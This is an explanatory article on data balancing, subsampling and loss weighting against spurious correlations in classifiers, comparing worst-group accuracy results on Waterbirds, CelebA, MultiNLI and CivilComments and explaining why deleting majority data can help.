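# Data balancing and subsampling against spurious correlations, and what they cost in accuracy on skewed data

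## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean to balance a dataset?

A classifier is a model that gives each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and training favours any feature that helps predict the label in those examples, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the label means. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives some examples. Most pictures of a tench in ImageNet, a large image collection, show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differ from hospital to hospital. Such links are called spurious correlations. They hold in most of the training data but fail in the rest, and a model that relies on them fails there too. Data balancing addresses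 this by changing the training set rather than the model. Practitioners delete examples from the large part of the data where the link holds, or give them less weight, until the misleading feature no longer predicts the label.

The usual example of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection, labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, puffins, mallards and the like) or a landbird (everything else), and pasted it onto a background of water or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. A network they trained on these pictures in the standard way reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted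 by its frequency in training, but only 60.0% on its worst combination. The worst combination is usually waterbirds on land, where Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the highest error in models large enough to fit every training picture.

A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95.0%, but wrong on every waterbird in a forest and every landbird on water. The network gets 60% on its worst group, so it is clearly using the bird to some extent, but it still relies on the background far more than it should.

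### Groups and two kinds of accuracy

Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, which in Waterbirds is the background. Each combination $g = (y, a)$ is a group, so Waterbirds, with two labels and two backgrounds, has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, which are large and follow the correlation. The correlation fails in the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Class labels come with any classification dataset, but group labels usually require someone to go through the data and record the attribute as well.

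A recent formal definition comes from *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers. It counts a label and an attribute value as spuriously correlated when

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training pictures, but 85.2% of the pictures with water and 1.6% of those with land. Taken alone, the inequality is too generous, because the shape of the bird's bill would satisfy it as well. What sets the background apart is that it points to the wrong label in the minority groups. A core feature, such as the anatomy of the bird, predicts the label equally well in every group.

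Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so changing the tide would not change the light, but the correlation is stable and could be useful. Such a correlation doesn't cause problems for a classifier as long as it holds in every group. For balancing, whether a correlation is causal therefore matters less than where it fails.

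Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model's answer on example $i$ gets worse:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{g} \hat p_g\, \hat L_g(\theta).$$

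The second form is the same sum arranged by group, where $\hat p_g = n_g/n$ is the share of the training set in group $g$ and $\hat L_g$ is the mean loss within that group. ERM needs no group labels, but it implicitly weights each group by its share of the training set. Landbirds on land make up 73.0% of the Waterbirds training set and waterbirds on land make up 1.2%, so reducing the first group's mean loss lowers the training objective 62 times as much as the same reduction in the second group's.

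For testing, let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of test examples from group $g$ that the model classifies correctly, and let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the test mix. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g q_g\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g.$$

Average accuracy depends on the mix $q$, but worst-group accuracy does not. This causes confusion with Waterbirds, because its test set has a different mix from its training set. In the validation and test sets, half of each species appears on each background, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) also describes. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split in 2019 because the small groups would otherwise have too few pictures to measure accuracy reliably. When they report an average, they weight the four group accuracies by the skewed training proportions. The background-only rule scores 95% with this weighting and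 50% on the unweighted test set.

### The four standard benchmarks

Most of this literature uses three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities; the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", because crowd workers often used these words when writing contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim.

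The training counts below follow LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*.

| Dataset | Label | Examples by attribute | | Class total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 | 1,113 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 | 138,503 |
| CelebA | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 | 24,267 |
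| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 | 68,656 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 | 68,897 |
| MultiNLI | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 | 68,622 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 | 238,523 |
| CivilComments | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 | 30,515 |

Some papers print the Waterbirds counts under the wrong group names. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps both the birds and the backgrounds, so the 3,498 landbirds on land become waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues list the sizes in the same wrong order, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the error. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give the smallest group as waterbirds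 on land, with 56 pictures. If those are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds, and the other 3,700 or so pictures must be landbirds. Balancing the classes therefore removes landbirds, though a reader relying on the swapped counts would expect it to remove waterbirds. The error doesn't affect the papers' accuracy figures.

The four correlations differ a good deal in kind. In Waterbirds the attribute nearly determines the label. In CelebA 24.2% of the women are blond against 2.0% of the men. Since most women are not blond either, a rule based only on gender could do no better than to answer "not blond" every time, which would be right for 85.1% of the training set. Blond men are the only really small group. In MultiNLI 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only about 7% of all pairs contain one, so the shortcut doesn't help with the rest. The link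 is weaker still in CivilComments, where 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the others.

ERM nonetheless left a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the two other datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019. On CelebA, average test accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%; on MultiNLI, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. Both averages are for test sets with roughly the same skewed mix of groups as the training data.

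LaBonte and colleagues point out two problems with the data. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which most papers leave uncorrected to keep their results comparable. CivilComments is used in two versions. The coarse one, shown in the table, has four groups, while the other keeps the eight identities separate, so worst-group scores from the two measure different things. Researchers still use both datasets, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, works with Waterbirds.

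### Subsampling, oversampling and loss weighting

There are three basic ways to balance a dataset, and each works either on classes or on groups.

Subsampling balances groups by randomly discarding examples from the larger ones until every group is the size of the smallest. The model is then trained with ERM on what is left. In Waterbirds, this leaves 56 pictures per group. Idrissi and colleagues draw the subsample once, before training starts, so the model never trains on the discarded examples.

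Oversampling keeps every example but changes how often each one is drawn. To fill each place in a training batch, the sampler picks a group, with equal probability for each, and then picks a random example from that group. Over 4,795 such draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times on average, while each landbird on land has roughly a one-in-three chance of being drawn at least once.

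Loss weighting also keeps everything, and leaves the draws alone, but multiplies the loss of each example by a factor. Sagawa and colleagues in 2020 used $1/\hat p_g$, the inverse of the group's share. For waterbirds on land the factor is about 86, and for landbirds on land about 1.4. Putting these weights into the ERM sum cancels the group sizes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_i(\theta)}{\hat p_{g_i}} = \sum_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

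Every group now has equal weight in the objective. Oversampling gives the same objective, up to a constant factor, when averaged over its random draws, and so does subsampling when averaged over the random choice of which examples to keep. Although the three methods are nearly equivalent in theory, the trained models can differ sharply in practice, especially when the model is large enough to fit every training example.

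Class balancing does the same things with $y$ in place of $g$ and needs no group labels, but it can leave the spurious correlation in place. Cutting the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds at random to 1,113 leaves, on average, 1,057 of them on land and 56 on water. The classes are then equal in size, but predicting the class from the background is still right 95% of the time. Group balancing removes the correlation, at least for the attribute that the annotators recorded. With 56 pictures in each group, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so $P(Y=y \mid A=a) = P(Y=y)$ and the inequality that defined the correlation no longer holds.

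The names for these operations are inconsistent across papers. "Reweighting" and "upweighting" can each mean either oversampling or loss weighting. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), for example, define upweighting with a formula that weights the loss, but implement it by sampling each group with equal probability.

| Operation | Idrissi and colleagues | LaBonte and colleagues | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 |
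|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | subsampling (SUBY by class, SUBG by group) | subsetting | – | subsampling |
| Oversampling | reweighting (RWY by class, RWG by group) | upsampling | upweighting | – |
| Loss weighting | – | upweighting | – | reweighting |

Other papers write "undersampling" or "downsampling" for subsampling.

Balancing methods predate the work on spurious correlations and come from research on class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another. For example, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) compared oversampling and undersampling of classes on three image datasets.

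### How much data group subsampling keeps

If a dataset has $m$ groups and the smallest has $n_{\min}$ examples, group subsampling keeps $m \times n_{\min}$ of the $n$ examples. The number of examples class subsampling keeps is the number of classes times the size of the smallest class.

| Dataset | Training examples | Kept by group subsampling | Kept by class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 × 56 = 224 (4.7%) | 2,226 (46.4%) |
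| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 (3.4%) | 48,534 (29.8%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 (4.4%) | 205,866 (99.9%) |
| CivilComments (coarse groups) | 269,038 | 4 × 12,731 = 50,924 (18.9%) | 61,030 (22.7%) |

Group subsampling discards more than 95% of the training set on three of the four benchmarks. This tends to lower average accuracy somewhat on skewed test data, but it often raises worst-group accuracy substantially. Unusually, MultiNLI's classes are almost equal from the start, so class balancing changes almost nothing. Group balancing, however, discards about 97% of the sentence pairs without a negation word, which are pairs in which the shortcut did not help anyway.

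The smallest group alone determines how many examples remain after subsampling. If CelebA had another million photographs of blond women, its subsampled set would still contain 5,548 images. In Waterbirds, 56 more pictures of waterbirds on land would double the subsampled set from 224 to 448.

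## How well does simple balancing work when group labels are available?

If the training set has group labels, balancing the groups takes a few lines of code. The case for simple balancing depends on how closely it matches the performance of more elaborate methods that use the same labels. The best known of these is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds.

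ERM and balancing both minimise a sum of the group losses with fixed weights $w_g$ that add up to one: $\hat p_g$ under ERM, and $1/m$ for each of the $m$ groups under balancing. Group DRO lets the weights move during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g\, \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The maximum puts all the weight on whichever group has the highest loss, so the objective is the mean loss of the worst group. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weight gradually. After each batch, it multiplies $w_g$ by $e^{\eta \hat L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. A group with low loss therefore loses weight under group DRO, whereas balancing keeps its weight at $1/m$ throughout training.

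### Seven methods on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Only group subsampling, group oversampling and group DRO use group labels in training. The other four are ERM, class subsampling, class oversampling and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains an ERM model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first model misclassified are repeated many times.

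They used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, for the photographs and BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for the text. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), plus additional settings for JTT, and trained each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 runs. For every method, including the four that ignore groups in training, they then kept the combination and training epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

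The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs, and the median time for one epoch.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 | 39 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 | 74 |
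| Class oversampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 | 19 |
| Group oversampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 | 39 |

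Group subsampling beat ERM by 5.3 points on average and came within 1.7 points of group DRO. MultiNLI accounts for all of group DRO's lead. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling averaged 82.2%, while group DRO and group oversampling both averaged 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues also ran a significance test on each dataset, and the three methods that use group labels differed significantly only on MultiNLI. The table doesn't report average accuracy, so it doesn't show how much balancing reduced accuracy on the majority groups.

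Subsampling did well despite keeping little data, and on Waterbirds it scored highest with just 224 pictures. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that practitioners should try subsampling first, partly because it is fast and, for reasons related to overfitting, depends less on regularisation. They also concluded that either these benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data don't make good use of it.

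Subsampling speeds up training on large datasets, where speed matters most, but not always on small ones. It shortens each epoch, which is one pass over the remaining training set, but training time also depends on how many epochs the model needs. On CelebA, the best subsampled model stopped after about 8 epochs of 5,548 images, or about 45,000 images in all, while the best group DRO model processed 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, the subsampled model needed about 175 epochs and group DRO needed 6, so subsampling processed more images (39,000 against 29,000).

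### Why balancing falls short on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, Group DRO reached 78.0%, against 69.6% for oversampling and 68.9% for subsampling, and balancing hardly improved on ERM. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too weak to justify such a strong intervention. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Removing the shortcut therefore gains little, and subsampling discards most of the data to do it. They argue that oversampling has a similar effect when training stops early, as it did here after two epochs. Group DRO can give more weight to the groups where the model does worst without weighting all six equally.

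The direct evidence for this conjecture is one hand-picked sentence pair, which illustrates it but doesn't test it. In the first sentence the narrator remembers who brought the coffee, and in the second the narrator has forgotten. The group DRO model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, and its prediction was sensitive to the word "remembering". Both balanced models misclassified the pair.

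A mild correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation in CivilComments is even weaker. In *Change is Hard*, a benchmark study of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the attribute reveals about the label, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and found 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. Yet on CivilComments, balancing the groups scored more than ten points higher than ERM and slightly higher than group DRO.

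MultiNLI's classes are equal in size from the start, so there is nothing to gain from balancing them. On the other three benchmarks, balancing the groups also evens out very unequal classes, and some of the gain seems to come from that. On CivilComments, class oversampling alone gained 6.2 points over ERM, compared with 10.7 for group oversampling. On CelebA, it gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 for group oversampling. The attribute is also rarer in MultiNLI. About 40% of the comments in CivilComments mention an identity, but only 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word. Balancing raises that share to half, which drastically changes the training distribution. Neither difference explains why group DRO does so well on MultiNLI, but they make the weaker results from balancing less surprising.

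In independent runs, Yang and colleagues also found that group DRO scored higher on MultiNLI (76.0%) than group oversampling (72.3%), group loss weighting (68.8%) and ERM (66.8%).

### Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it

All the scores in the large table depend on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues also repeated the selection without those labels, using the settings and epoch with the highest average validation accuracy for each method. The last column here shows the original means minus the losses they report.

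| Method | Mean, chosen by worst-group accuracy | Loss | Mean, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Class oversampling | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Group oversampling | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

Every method lost between 10 and 24 points when tuned without group labels. Group subsampling lost the least and moved into first place, so it is the safest of the seven in this setting. The setting is a little artificial, though, because anyone with group labels for the training set could set some of those examples aside for validation. ERM with group labels only in the validation set (73.5%) beat group DRO with group labels only in the training set (65.6%). This helps anyone with a limited annotation budget, because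 validation sets are usually much smaller. CelebA, for example, has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images.

Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model because the worst group barely affects it. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set. In a validation set with the same mix, a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one point of average accuracy, and a small improvement on dark-haired people could offset that loss. Among 50 settings and dozens of epochs, the model with the highest average accuracy can easily be one that misclassifies most blond men.

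Choosing when to stop training by worst-class accuracy requires only ordinary class labels. It avoids most of the loss in worst-group accuracy that comes from stopping at the highest overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared both rules with the ideal stopping point, chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set. On average over 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points below the ideal with the worst-class rule and 10.2 points below it with the overall-accuracy rule.

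| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 13.7 |

The CelebA figures show why the rule helps. Blond men are 5.7% of blond people, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy on the blond class by 5.7 points, a noticeable drop. The rule should work less well where the worst group is a small part of a large class. The two studies also measured different things, since Idrissi and colleagues chose hyperparameters as well as epochs, while this table covers only when to stop. Even so, the penalty of 10 to 24 points comes largely from using average accuracy, which a practitioner without group labels doesn't have to use.

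### Why ERM scores 80% on CelebA here and under 50% elsewhere

Careful model selection also raises the baseline. ERM reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' runs. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 41.1% in 2019 for ERM trained on the same photographs, and *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still lists 47.2%.

The high score came from an unusually well-tuned model. The five best ERM settings on CelebA all had a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the smallest value in the search. The best of them used large batches of 128 images and stopped after about 40 of the 60 epochs, with the stopping point chosen using group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, ERM lost 9.4 points on average across the four benchmarks.

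Model selection alone does not explain the gap. Yang and colleagues picked their ERM model by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, the most favourable criterion possible, and it still reached only 62.6% on CelebA. Their search for image models varied the learning rate and batch size but not the weight decay, and their CelebA runs lasted at most about 24 epochs. Stronger regularisation and longer training probably explain much of the remaining 17 points, although no one has separated their effects in these experiments.

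How much balancing appears to help depends on the baseline. Group subsampling's 85.6% on CelebA is 5.9 points above the tuned ERM model and 38.4 points above the ERM model that Li and colleagues list. The larger figure includes gains that tuning ERM alone could have achieved. When a paper reports a gain of 30 or 40 points on CelebA, the first thing to check is how thoroughly the ERM baseline was tuned.

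### Where balancing ranks in later comparisons

The scores of Idrissi and colleagues date from 2021, and later work has added new methods and a larger independent test. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each of 20 algorithms and reran the best setting with three random seeds. In the part of the study where all methods could use group labels, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the scores are best cases for every method and somewhat higher than a practitioner should expect.

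The paper reports average worst-group accuracies over all 12 datasets of 70.8% for group loss weighting, 69.8% for group oversampling, 69.6% for group DRO and 62.0% for ERM. For three of the datasets, however, the figures used in these averages don't match the paper's detailed results. On CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays from two hospitals, ERM misclassified every image in its worst group, but the average uses an accuracy of 50.1%. The last column below therefore averages only the nine datasets on which the figures agree.

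| Method, with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 64.7 |
| Group oversampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Group loss weighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 73.9 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 72.0 |

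LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups. DFR (deep feature reweighting) trains a model with ERM, then retrains only its last layer on group-balanced data.

Loss weighting is still first on the nine datasets, but it leads LISA by only a third of a point and group DRO by one point. In the detailed worst-group figures for all 12 datasets, group DRO leads loss weighting by 63.9% to 63.5%. The sensible reading is that simple balancing still did about as well as group DRO when other researchers tested it two years later.

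The table also shows that such rankings are noisy. Oversampling and loss weighting have the same objective on average, yet one scores 9.2 points higher on Waterbirds and the other 3.5 points higher on MultiNLI. Sixteen draws of hyperparameters may not be enough to find good settings for both. A paper that uses only one of them as its balancing baseline can make balancing look much weaker than it is.

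Balancing also helped on CheXpert, a dataset outside the four standard benchmarks where the task is to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any disease. Loss weighting raised worst-group accuracy there from 50.2% to 75.7%. It changed nothing on ImageNetBG, which tests image classifiers on unfamiliar backgrounds. That dataset has no group labels and its classes are already equal in size, so loss weighting reduces to ERM.

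*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) compares its method, SCER, with group oversampling. SCER averages the network's internal representations within each group. Differences between the averages of groups with the same label but different attributes give a spurious direction, and differences between labels within one attribute value give a core direction. A regularization term penalizes the classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core direction. SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 77.7% and 87.4% for group oversampling.

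However, those two oversampling scores come from Yang and colleagues, and the comparison leaves out loss weighting, which did better than oversampling on both datasets in the same study. SCER leads the best balancing results in these papers by about two points; those results are 89.1% for subsampling on Waterbirds and 89.7% for loss weighting on CelebA. The fairest comparison is on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, because Park and colleagues did not take those baseline scores from Yang and colleagues. ERM got 30.9% on ColorMNIST, oversampling 72.2%, group DRO 73.1% and SCER 73.6%, so balancing alone achieved almost all of the improvement over ERM.

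Instead of plain balancing, Li and colleagues use two stronger baselines, group DRO and DFR, whose worst-group accuracies average 82.0% and 81.5% on the four standard benchmarks. Their own method, NSF, also averages 82.0%, without any group labels. It matches group DRO because it leads by almost ten points on CivilComments, while it trails on the other three benchmarks. NSF still uses balancing. It infers which examples belong to the minority by checking whether their features lie closer to the centre of another class, then retrains the classifier on equal numbers of inferred minority and majority examples. On Waterbirds, this step alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%.

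With group labels, simple balancing performs about as well as group DRO on most datasets but clearly worse on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it scores about two points below the best specialised method covered here. The evidence on subsampling is older, because none of these three later comparisons includes a method that deletes data.

Better pretraining may narrow the differences further. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on Waterbirds from several starting points. After pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, ERM reached 51.2% worst-group accuracy, and balancing the last layer with DFR raised it to 80.4%. After pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, ERM alone reached 82.7%, and DFR added only 4.8 points.

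## Why can deleting data work better than using all of it?

Idrissi and colleagues got higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by training on a balanced subsample of 224 images than by training on all 4,795, even though more training data normally improves a classifier. Part of the reason is that balancing changes the goal of training, and this change would help small groups even if the data were unlimited.

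Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, show this with two classes that differ in a single measurement. Suppose the measurement follows a bell curve in each class, the two centres are two standard deviations apart, and one class is 100 times as common as the other. The classifier with the fewest errors on this mix will only predict the rare class when the evidence outweighs odds of 100 to 1. By their formula, it misses

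$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln 100}{\Delta}\right) \approx 90\%$$

of the rare class, where $\Delta = 2$ is the distance between the centres and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. More data of the same kind would not lower that figure. If the two classes were equally common, the best boundary would lie halfway between them and miss 16% of the rare class. It would also misclassify 16% of the common class, up from 0.05%.

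Loss weighting changes the goal in the same way without deleting any data. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that the two methods produce the same model when data is unlimited, so any advantage of deletion must come from training on a finite sample. The three main explanations concern memorisation, the tails of the data and the scarcity of minority examples.

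### Loss weights wear off when a model fits every example

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They tried 17 weightings of the loss, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, this effect had disappeared. Taking the majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, 82% of the weightings gave the same label to a typical test picture. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

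Deleting pictures from one class did have a lasting effect. The network then assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. The margin of example $i$ is $m_i = y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$, which is positive when the model is right. The usual classification loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m_i})$, or roughly $e^{-m_i}$ once the margin is large. If the model already classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by multiplying all its parameters by a growing factor $c$. With a weight $\omega_i$ on the example, the loss becomes

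$$\omega_i\, e^{-c\,m_i} = e^{-(c\,m_i - \ln \omega_i)}.$$

The weight only subtracts a constant from a margin that keeps growing. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1. Subtracting 4.1 matters a great deal when the scaled margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

In the long run, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, and the parameters turn towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

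$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w \cdot x_i).$$

This is the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, and not on the weights. ERM, oversampling and loss weighting therefore all reach the same boundary. Subsampling can reach a different one because, as Idrissi and colleagues point out, it probably removes some of the support vectors.

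The argument applies when the model can separate the training data perfectly, and the exact result holds for linear models. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain why the effect of weighting also fades in deep networks. It can fade slowly, though. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners usually train BERT for three or four.

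### A large majority makes the shortcut cheaper to learn

Weighted and unweighted training end at the same boundary, but this doesn't explain why that boundary is bad for the minority. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues investigated why by training networks of different widths on CelebA, with the loss weighted by group. The narrowest network could not fit all the training pictures, and it misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Wide networks fitted every training picture and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of their worst test group, blond men. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

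The wide networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly, so they must have used details of those photographs that did not carry over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorisation and define it precisely in a linear model. Each example has a core feature (the label plus noise), a spurious feature (the attribute plus much less noise) and many pure noise features. With enough noise features, each example's noise pattern is nearly perpendicular to all the others. The model can then correct its prediction on one example by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of that example's noise pattern to the parameters, with almost no effect on any other prediction.

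Each correction makes the parameters larger. If the squared length of a noise pattern is $\sigma^2$, adding $\alpha$ times the pattern changes the example's score by $\alpha\sigma^2$ and adds $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the squared size of the parameters. Moving the score by one unit requires $\alpha = 1/\sigma^2$, which adds $1/\sigma^2$ to the squared size. The max-margin classifier is, up to scale, the smallest set of parameters that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so of two ways to fit the data, training ends with the one that needs less memorisation.

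A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples. A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise the examples, in all groups, where noise makes the core feature misleading or too weak. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

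where the $\gamma$s are positive constants, $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $n$ is the total. The upper bound applies to the best shortcut model and the lower bound to every model that ignores the shortcut.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them from the minority, and that the spurious feature has no noise while the core feature indicates the wrong label 16% of the time. If we count only outright errors, the model has to memorise the following numbers of examples.

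| Training set | Using the spurious feature | Using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 majority, 1,000 minority | 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 majority, 1,000 minority | 1,000 | about 320 |

Before subsampling, a model has to memorise less if it uses the shortcut than if it uses the core feature. Deleting 8,000 majority examples removes four fifths of the memorisation needed with the core feature, but doesn't change the amount needed with the shortcut. Loss weighting doesn't change either amount.

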